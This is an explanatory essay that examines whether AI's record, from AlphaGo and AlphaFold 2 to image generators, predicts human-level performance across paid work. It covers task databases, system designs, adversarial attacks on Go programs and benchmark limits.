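# Whether AI's progress from image generation to protein folding predicts human-level performance across paid work

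## The argument and what it predicts

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do mental tasks such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Over the past ten years it has produced results that many AI researchers did not expect so soon. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, at the board game Go. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem scientists had worked on for fifty years. Image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E 3 turn a line of text into a picture that can pass for a photograph. Language models can now write working software.

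Many people infer from this record that AI will come to match humans at most or all economically relevant tasks, meaning pieces of work that people are paid to do, including physical work. This inference is the extrapolation argument. Its predictions depend on how "match", "most" and "task" are defined, since each word has several meanings.

### How the systems learn

All four successes are built on neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each layer passes numbers to the next, and adjustable values called weights determine how strongly one unit affects another. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from what its developers wanted, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network has learned patterns that no programmer wrote down.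 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, gives the example of an image network whose first layers may learn to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces and objects.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. To train a leading model, developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

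Reinforcement learning can train a system without examples of the right answer. The system makes an attempt, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This works for Go, because every finished game has a winner, and for programming when the program either passes its tests or fails them. These are checkable tasks, meaning that somebody can score the result quickly, cheaply and reliably, which is not true of writing a eulogy.

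AlphaGo is a specialised system, built for one kind of task, and it cannot write an email. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous stock of writing, then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning, until it follows instructions and solves problems. The result is a general model, a single model that people use for many kinds of task. The line between specialised and general systems is not sharp, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts AlphaFold 3, a successor of AlphaFold 2, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of its kind to related problems such as how proteins interact. A general model becomes an agent when developers give it tools, such as a web browser, and software that lets it act over many steps to finish a task. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with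 a scoring rule.

### The premises

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, presents the successes as a single line of development. In *From games to biology and beyond*, written ten years after AlphaGo's win in Seoul, Hassabis (2026) says the win signalled that the laboratory had the techniques to take on real scientific problems. The laboratory turned next to protein structure. It later built AlphaProof, which combines a language model with methods from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. AlphaProof and a companion system together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2025 a version of Gemini, Google's general model, reached gold. Hassabis sees these strands converging on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.

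Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and does not claim that a general system is nearly finished. His list of what it would still need includes an understanding of the physical world, the ability to call on tools like AlphaFold, and a kind of creativity that AlphaGo lacked. AlphaGo found a new strategy in Go, but Hassabis wants a system that could invent a game as deep as Go.

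In *Visualizing the deep learning revolution* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, based his argument on the breadth of AI's progress across vision, games, language and science. Image models had gone from producing basic shapes to photorealistic pictures and video. Game-playing systems had moved from simple Atari games to strategy games that need long planning. Language models had begun to reason and write code, and the scientific examples included protein folding and mathematical proofs. Ngo observed that it had become hard to name tasks AI cannot do, that the progress had come mainly from scaling up simple algorithms without a comparable advance in theoretical understanding, and that most experts had not foreseen it.

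Ngo's essay is more concerned with the dangers of AGI than with jobs. The year before, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) had moved from past progress to a forecast more plainly and more cautiously in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They wrote that the rapid pace of advances "highlights the possibility" of AGI within years or decades. They used AGI to mean a system that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as writing software, formulating new scientific theories and running a company.

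Neither Hassabis nor Ngo lays the reasoning out step by step. Aimed at paid work, it needs something like these five premises:

1. Since 2016 AI systems have matched or beaten skilled humans at several difficult tasks that have little in common with each other.
2. One family of methods produced these successes, namely neural networks trained with growing amounts of compute and data.
3. Economically relevant tasks resemble the tasks that AI has already mastered, in whatever respects decide whether these methods work.
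4. Progress carries over from task to task, so that developers need not start afresh on each one.
5. Developers will keep adding compute, data and better algorithms, and these will keep paying off, for long enough to reach the tasks that remain.

Conclusion: AI will match humans across economically relevant tasks.

Hassabis and Ngo would probably defend the fourth premise in different ways. In Hassabis's account, engineers applied a set of techniques, chiefly search and reinforcement learning, first to Go, then to proteins, then to mathematics. Techniques spread this way only when people adapt them. Ngo's emphasis on scale suggests that a single model can instead get better at many things at once because it is bigger and trained on more data. If progress spreads that way, nobody has to build separate systems for bookkeeping and drafting leases.

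The fifth premise also covers more than larger training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more compute while they work on a problem.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Case histories of the individual systems show whether the successes were as complete as described in premise 1, and whether they came from a shared method, as described in premise 2. Whether paid work resembles the successes (premise 3) is a question about sampling, and the familiar objection that narrow success is no step towards general ability applies to this premise. Correlations between scores on unlike benchmarks bear on whether progress carries over, and trends in compute and performance bear on whether it will last. Researchers can also test the conclusion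 directly by giving AI systems samples of paid work, but only for the part of the economy that the samples cover.

### What counts as matching a human

People differ widely in skill, so "human level" covers a range. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a scale that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew up to deal with this. A general system is "Competent" when it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" when it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo is classed as a narrow "Virtuoso" system.

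The choice of comparison group matters as much as the percentile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing their scores with those of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system might score above the median on all ten and still draft a worse merger agreement than a corporate lawyer, since most adults have never drafted one. Burnell and colleagues say that such tests cannot replace trials on the work a system is meant to do.

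For paid work, the more natural comparison is with people who do it for a living. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, collected assignments from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the human's finished work against the AI's, with both unlabelled. In the general form of this test, AI matches humans at a task when a competent judge rates its work at least as good as a qualified worker's, regardless of cost. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, used a stricter condition, under which machines had to do the work without help and both better and more cheaply than human workers.

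### One job, twenty-five tasks

A claim about all paid work needs some account of what that work consists of, and forecasters seldom give one. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* makes this complaint at length. When someone predicts an AI that can do anything a human can do, the essay recommends asking them what they think a human can do.

O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists occupations and the tasks that make them up. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,796 entries. An edition archived in 2020 covered 923 occupations at this level of detail, so the average occupation has about twenty tasks.

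O*NET's entry for *Biochemists and Biophysicists* lists twenty-five tasks. One of them, determining the three-dimensional structure of biological macromolecules, is close to what AlphaFold does, and its importance rating is 80 out of 100. Seven tasks rate higher, including publishing and presenting findings (93), teaching and supervising students (88), managing laboratory teams (86), writing grant proposals (84) and running experiments with equipment such as lasers and mass spectrometers (81). Designing or building laboratory equipment that a project needs is further down the list. So a system can excel at a central scientific task of this occupation and leave most of the job unchanged.

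If AI matched biochemists at fifteen of their twenty-five tasks, it could do most of a biochemist's tasks, but a laboratory would still need somebody for the other ten. Across the whole economy, AI could match humans at nine-tenths of the tasks in the database without covering one complete occupation, if every occupation kept a tenth that AI could not do. The biochemist's fifteen tasks are 60% of the total by number, but they may be a larger or smaller share by importance, hours or wages.

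Desk jobs divide in the same way. O*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* lists fourteen tasks, most of which concern documents, research and filing. But paralegals also meet clients, call on witnesses to testify and appraise property for estate planning.

AI researchers give very different forecasts depending on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The date at which respondents gave even odds was roughly seventy years later for occupations, although the two dates should be about the same if occupations are bundles of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. They suggest that the wording alone may have produced the gap, that respondents may have considered physical work only when they pictured whole occupations,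 or that respondents may have predicted what employers would have machines do rather than what machines could do.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

The most modest version of the conclusion is that AI will match humans at most tasks done on a computer. A more ambitious version covers all such tasks, and the most ambitious covers all paid tasks, including physical ones. Ngo and colleagues' definition, which refers to a "wide range" of cognitive tasks, is close to the modest version. Grace and colleagues asked about every task, as in the most ambitious version, with a few exceptions such as jury service, where being human is part of the purpose.

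The "most" version is compatible with many failures, but a single lasting exception would refute the "all" version. The most ambitious version also requires machines that can do physical work, such as wiring a house or lifting a patient, and evidence from Go, images and code applies to that work only if premise 3 is true.

Deciding which occupations count as computer work also involves judgement. To choose occupations for their benchmark, Patwardhan and colleagues had a language model label each task in an occupation as digital or not, and weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. They called the occupation "predominantly digital" if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total, so up to 40% of the work in such an occupation can be non-digital.

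### Ability, date and use

Even a settled version of the conclusion doesn't specify when it will come true. Hassabis says that AGI is "on the horizon" without naming a year, and Ngo and colleagues allow years or decades. The first four premises could all hold even if AI took a century to master the last tasks. Only premise 5 concerns time, and getting a date from it requires a rate of progress and an estimate of how much progress remains. Ngo's observation that experts failed to foresee the progress gives a reason to doubt anyone who calls a task decades away. The strength of that reason depends on the record of past forecasts and on whether the errors were mostly in one direction.

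Whether AI will be used for paid work is a separate question from whether it can do the work, and none of the five premises covers employers, customers or the law. Grace and colleagues excluded adoption from their survey by telling respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Morris and colleagues also exclude it from their definition of AGI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they require only that a system could substitute for human labour, because legal, ethical and safety concerns may hold back its deployment regardless of its ability.

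Patwardhan and colleagues treat adoption figures as a lagging indicator of what AI can do, because electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy after their invention. Field data from firms measure use more directly than ability, since an employer may leave a capable system idle for many reasons. Some of those reasons may never go away. For example, a patient may want a human therapist, however well a machine does the job.

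## Go and protein structure, two successes of specialised systems

The first two premises of the extrapolation argument are that AI systems have matched or beaten skilled humans at several different tasks, and that one family of methods made this possible. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 are useful for checking both premises because the same laboratory built the two systems and described each design in detail.

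### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. A program could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to its end, but there are too many for any computer to examine. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with about 35 and 80 for chess. AlphaGo therefore used one neural network to select a few promising moves at each step and another to judge positions without playing them out.

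The policy network proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, raising the probability it gave to the move the human expert had played. In positions it had not seen before, it picked the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

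The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same outcome. Its error on new positions was about twice its error on the training positions. Self-play solved this problem too. The improved policy network played 30 million games against itself, DeepMind trained the value network on one position from each, and the gap between the two errors almost vanished.

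AlphaGo combined the networks in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one simulated line of play at a time. For every move a in a position s, the search stores the number of times it has tried the move, N, the average value of the positions the move led to, Q, and the probability that the policy network gave it, P. Each simulation follows the move with the highest total of

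Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The term u is an exploration bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate. Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1. Move A has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.40 and 9 visits, so its total is 0.50 + 0.40/10 = 0.54. Move B has an average value of 0.45, a probability of 0.20 and 1 visit, so its total is 0.45 + 0.20/2 = 0.55. The next simulation tries B, although A has the higher average value. If B's average stays at 0.45, its total drops to about 0.52 and the search goes back to A. In the full rule, the bonus also grows slowly with the total number of visits to the position, so the search eventually returns to a neglected move.

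When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, AlphaGo evaluates it with the value network and also plays the game out with a fast, crude policy to see who wins. The version that weighted the two results equally played best. The search then updates the averages along the path it took, and when time runs out AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most. The original policy network, trained only on human moves, worked better inside the search than the stronger self-play copy. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human players choose from a wider range of promising moves.

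In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one, a result that many experts had thought a decade away. According to Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, the system's Move 37 in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played and helped it win. An equally improbable move helped Lee win game four, his only victory.

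### Playing without human games

AlphaGo began with human examples, but its successor AlphaGo Zero used none. It started from random moves and became, in Hassabis's judgement, arguably the strongest player in history. AlphaZero then applied the approach to Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), given only the rules. It mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, one of the best specialised chess programs of the time.

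*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how KataGo, a freely available Go program with the same style of training, improves with nobody to learn from. A single network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Tree search looks ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training shifts the network's suggestions towards the moves that the search selected, and its estimates towards the actual results of the games. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

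AlphaZero used one method for several tasks, without a fresh design for each, but all of them were two-player games in which both players see the whole board. The rules of such a game determine exactly what follows from any move, so the computer can generate as much experience as its owners can pay for.

### Losing to a weak program

KataGo plays Go far better than any human. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program designed solely to beat it. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as its results improved. It learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

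The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A hard-coded restriction on passing stopped the attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched program. The new adversary leads KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

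Searching further ahead only partly protected KataGo from the adversary. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 97.3% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

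Yet the adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy by studying the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of online games without a computer's help. The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Other players have used the strategy against several other leading programs, and Wang and colleagues cite a parallel project by Timbers and colleagues in which an adversary beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 simulations per move.

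KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer versions of KataGo and tried two others:

- **Training on ring positions.** A new adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations, using a different trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. Another beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 simulations, again with a ring.
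- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary and then retrained the adversary against the hardened KataGo. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. A newly trained one won 81% at 512 simulations with less than 5% of the defender's compute, but only 4% at 4,096.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 simulations.

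The defences did make attacks require more computation, and defending against any one fixed attack took little. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. The newest program they attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not hold for current programs. However, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original attack as evidence that strong game-playing systems are easy to exploit.

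"Superhuman" in Go therefore describes results against the opponents a program normally plays. Professionals and other strong programs rarely steer a game towards giant rings, and a program that trains against itself may rarely encounter them either. Average results are weak evidence of how a program will play in such positions, even ones a novice could handle after a short explanation. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol still supports premise 1, because the program beat a great player under ordinary match conditions. But a system can be better than every human on average and worse than a beginner in particular cases, and this matters more when somebody has a reason to look for those cases. Wang and colleagues mention automated financial trading, where a rival could profit from such a weakness.

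### From a sequence to a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported that laboratories had solved the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, while databases held the amino-acid sequences of billions. AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence.

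Besides the protein's own sequence, AlphaFold 2 uses the sequences of its evolutionary relatives, lined up so that corresponding amino acids share a column. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so columns that change together suggest positions that are close together in the fold. AlphaFold 2 can also use the known structures of a few similar proteins.

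The main part of the network keeps two tables, one with information about each amino acid in each related sequence and the other with information about each pair of positions in the protein. The network refines both through 48 blocks of layers, many of which use attention, a mechanism that sets how much each entry draws on every other entry. Information passes between the tables, so the network uses evolutionary evidence to update its estimate of the protein's geometry and uses that estimate to reinterpret the evidence. Some layers compare all three sides of a triangle of positions and can correct a pair that doesn't fit. For example, if A is 5 units from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be 20 apart.

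The structure module then converts the tables into a shape. It treats every amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. The pieces don't have to stay joined as they move, so the module can adjust every region of the chain at once. AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back through the whole network several times to refine it. It also estimates how reliable its prediction is at each amino acid.

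DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results, adjusting it to reduce the distance between predicted and measured atom positions. It also trained the network to fill in hidden parts of the aligned sequences, which helped it learn evolutionary patterns without solved structures. A first trained model then predicted structures for about 350,000 further sequences. DeepMind kept the predictions the model rated as reliable and trained a new model on a mix of these and the experimental structures.

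### The CASP test

Researchers compare prediction methods in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories supply structures they have solved but not yet published, so entrants, who receive only the sequences, cannot look up the answers. Independent assessors score the predictions.

A common CASP score is the global distance test, or GDT. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. Suppose that in a protein of 100 amino acids, 70 lie within 1 ångström, 85 within 2, 95 within 4 and 98 within 8. The GDT is (70 + 85 + 95 + 98) / 4 = 87. The two amino acids outside the 8-ångström limit lower the score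 by the same amount whether they are 9 ångströms out or 90, so a badly placed loose end lowers the score only slightly.

AlphaFold 2's predictions had a median GDT above 90 at the CASP14 competition in 2020. Jumper and colleagues report that its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that 70 out of nearly 100 predictions were as accurate as experiments. The system also did well outside the competition, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on about 3,000 newer structures that had no close match in its training data.

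So premise 1 also holds for protein structure, but "matching humans" means something different than it does in Go. AlphaGo did the same task as Lee Sedol, whereas AlphaFold 2 reproduces many of the results that structural biologists get by measuring proteins, without taking any measurements itself.

### What is still hard to predict

AlphaFold 2 succeeded at predicting the structures of single proteins, where there is now little room for improvement. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the organisers' overview of CASP16, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report almost no gain in accuracy between 2022 and 2024. They think most predictions already agree with experiments as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. An assessor also used some predictions to suggest improvements to three of the measured structures.

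But proteins usually work in groups and bind to other molecules. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* explains that AlphaFold 3, which became available during CASP16, also covers ions, small molecules and nucleic acids such as DNA and RNA. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found it slightly better for protein complexes than methods based on AlphaFold 2, but the advantage disappeared when researchers had AlphaFold 2 generate very many candidates. In CASP's official ranking, AlphaFold 3 beat AlphaFold 2 on easier targets but not on harder ones.

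Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the best predictions had a median score of about 0.8 for reproducing the contacts between the parts of a complex, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They believe this is still short of experimental accuracy. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially difficult, probably because the two molecules have no shared evolutionary history from which to infer where they touch. A group that combined AlphaFold with an older, physics-based method did best on the eight complexes of this kind, but scored poorly on three of them. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that researchers have since added almost two million complexes to AlphaFold's public database. They chose complexes that AlphaFold had predicted with high confidence, so the additions don't show how well it does on the difficult cases.

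Predictions are worse for RNA. In CASP16, nearly all predictions were poor when no similar structure was known, and neural networks did no better than traditional methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of training data, though RNA may also be a harder problem. The archive holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, and it released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

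AlphaFold 3 placed about half of the small drug-like molecules accurately enough to meet the stricter standard that Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist would want. No method predicted well how tightly the molecules bind, even when entrants had the experimental structure.

Many proteins also move between several shapes as they work. CASP16 had ten targets with more than one distinct shape, and assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one of these included an accurate structure for a previously unknown shape. This may be because DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to produce the single structure most likely to appear in the archive.

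Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that progress seems "to have stalled", though they expect more data, better algorithms and combinations with physics-based methods to restart it. CASP17 took place in 2026, and Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and for complexes involving antibodies. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects from their results. Mao and Yang give ranks but no accuracy figures, and a team can rank first even when every team's predictions are poor, so their report doesn't show whether progress has resumed.

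### What the two systems share

AlphaFold 2 does not fit well with Hassabis's account that AlphaGo's techniques were later applied to proteins. It learns from known protein structures rather than by trial and error, and it neither plays against itself nor searches a tree of alternatives. Hassabis himself names the mathematics system AlphaProof, not AlphaFold, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture.

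Besides using neural networks, both systems learned first from human work, AlphaGo from expert games and AlphaFold 2 from laboratory results. Both then trained on material they had produced themselves. In Go the rules settle who won each self-play game, whereas AlphaFold 2's developers could use only the model's own confidence to decide which predicted structures to keep. Hassabis, David Silver and Koray Kavukcuoglu co-wrote the papers on both systems.

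Premise 2 is therefore true if "one family of methods" means training neural networks by many small adjustments to their weights, but false if it means AlphaGo's combination of search and self-play. The premise's other claim, that growing amounts of compute and data also drove the progress, doesn't fit AlphaFold 2 very well. AlphaFold 2's main training run took about eleven days on 128 processor cores, which is tiny by the standards of today's leading models. The first AlphaFold, which won the 2018 round of CASP, had a different type of network at its core, and DeepMind redesigned the system entirely for 2020. When Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the new design to see what each contributed, they found that many mechanisms mattered.

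This also bears on premise 4, that progress carries over from task to task. Attention had succeeded in language processing before DeepMind adapted it to proteins, so a technique did cross from one field to another. Making it work there took people who knew a lot about proteins. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses that AlphaFold also rested on decades of experiments to determine protein structures.

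The table sets out what each system needed.

| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or simulator | Exact rules of Go | Exact rules of Go | No simulator of folding; a physics program only tidied the finished structure |
| Data from people | 30 million positions from expert games | None | The public archive of solved structures, and databases of about two billion sequences |
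| Data of its own making | Self-play games | Self-play games | Predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences |
| Score in training | Agreement with the expert's move, then win or loss | Agreement with the search's choice, and win or loss | Distance from the measured atom positions |

General models have begun to attempt AlphaFold's task. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well coding agents could predict protein structures within fixed time limits. According to a summary written by a language model and published with the paper, the agents did reasonably well when they could use databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without them. They were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts. AlphaFold 2 is good at this. At CASP16, its built-in confidence estimates were better than any independent method at picking out the most accurate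 of several thousand candidate structures.

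## Image generation and code, two skills absorbed by general models

AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 each do one job. Image generation and programming also began with specialised systems, but people now get both from the general models that answer their questions and draft their letters. These two skills are therefore a better test than Go or protein folding of whether progress carries over from task to task, which is premise 4 of the extrapolation argument.

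### From rival networks to diffusion

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator classifies an image as either a real photograph or the generator's work. Training adjusts the discriminator to classify more accurately and the generator to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies more often, so both improve.

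GANs eventually produced convincing faces of people who don't exist, but users had little control over the result. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, point out that a GAN can only imitate the style of its training images, and that the user typically can't choose the background or the person's gender. Training was also unstable. The generator often ended up producing only a few images that reliably fooled its opponent.

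Diffusion models, which overtook GANs in the early 2020s, use a single network and a simpler exercise. Developers take a training image and mix random noise into every pixel:

noisy pixel = a × original pixel + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1.

The picture is almost intact when a is close to 1, and only static remains when a is close to 0. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the random noise is −0.5, a is 0.8 and b is 0.6. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.10. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and predicts the noise. If it predicts −0.5, reversing the formula gives (0.10 + 0.30) / 0.8 = 0.5, the original value. If it predicts −0.4, the result is 0.425, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers add the noise themselves, so they already know the right answer and nobody has to grade the predictions.

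A single pixel value of 0.10 could come from many different mixtures of image and noise. The network can estimate the noise accurately only from the surrounding pixels and what it has learned about pictures, for example that a patch of sky is mostly one colour. Learning to remove noise therefore amounts to learning what images look like.

To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a little of it, and the cycle repeats, often a few dozen times. Removing all the estimated noise at once would produce a blur, because the starting noise is compatible with countless pictures and the network's estimate of the picture is close to their average. With small steps, a vague dark shape can appear early and become a tree in later steps.

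Text guides the process through captions. During training the network also receives a caption, in the form of numbers from a language model, and learns how the caption changes the likely picture. When generating, many systems estimate the noise twice, with the user's text and without it, and then exaggerate the difference:

estimate used = estimate without text + w × (estimate with text − estimate without text).

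If the estimate for a pixel is 0.20 without text and 0.30 with it, and w is 5, the program uses 0.70. A higher w makes the pictures match the request more closely but vary less.

DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion brought diffusion to the public in 2022 as separate products. ChatGPT later offered images by writing a prompt and passing it to DALL-E 3. In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, the general model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI describes this version as autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, each depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model builds a sentence. Google's Gemini family also includes models that produce both text and images.

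Image generation only partly fits Ngo's account of scaled-up simple algorithms. More compute and data improved every kind of generator, but developers also changed the algorithms.

### Telling generated photographs from real ones

Kramer and colleagues tested how well people can spot a generated face. They took 96 photographs, had ChatGPT produce a similar but fictional person for each, and adjusted the colour, brightness and blur of the new images to resemble the originals. The 110 participants each judged 96 faces, half of them real, and were right 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Kramer and colleagues estimate that participants recognised 62% of real photographs but only 20% of generated ones, because they tended to call faces real.

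A larger experiment had a very different result. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed 1,664 adults 20 portraits each, drawn from real photographs and from images of the same people generated by GPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Participants were right 85.2% of the time. Unlike Kramer's participants, they practiced on four images with feedback, and the researchers had not adjusted the generated images to match the photographs' flaws. Either difference might explain part of the gap, but neither experiment tested this.

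Other studies fall in between. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, collected about 287,000 judgements from over 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62% of the time. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult portraits and found 54% accuracy among 165 users. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of generated images and 74% of real photographs, but accuracy on individual generated images ranged from 32% to 99%. According to Kellogg Insight, Northwestern University's business-school magazine, people did better on complex scenes such as group photographs, where the generator had more chances to make mistakes such as strange hair or inconsistent lighting.

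AI can make photographs that fool most people, particularly portraits, but a study's headline figure depends heavily on which images the researchers picked. Fooling people is also a rather odd test of professional skill, because a client who commissions a picture usually wants particular things in particular places and may not care whether it could pass for a photograph.

### Layout, repeated edits and 3D models

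Image generators still make mistakes when instructions specify an exact layout. *BizGenEval* (2026), a benchmark of commercial graphics, includes a request to put panel labels such as "(A)" strictly inside the top-left corner of each panel. All three models in its published comparison got this wrong, including Google's Nano Banana Pro. *NumBench* (2026) found that commercial generators also produce the wrong number of objects, and that the difficulty depended mainly on the number requested.

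The harder tests in *GenOlympiad* (2026) are designed to probe the limits of the best current models. Nano Banana Pro led the dedicated image models with a strict score of 23.9 and a more lenient score of 40.0. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, rewrote the prompts, the strict score of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 rose from 14.9 to 33.0. The rewritten prompts barely helped with spatial and 3D reasoning, which suggests that the weakness there comes from the image model rather than the wording of the prompts.

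Designers also revise a picture many times, and small errors build up. *MTEdit* (2026) tested editing models on eight successive edits to an image. Most of them, including leading commercial ones, lost visual quality as the edits went on, and some produced visible blemishes in the sky by the eighth. *Agent Banana* (2026) identifies one cause: some generators redraw the whole picture for every edit, so areas nobody asked to change drift towards textures the model tends to produce. Each version can still look realistic on its own. Researchers may have missed the problem because, as *ACEdit* (2026) notes, the available benchmarks include only three to five edits in a row.

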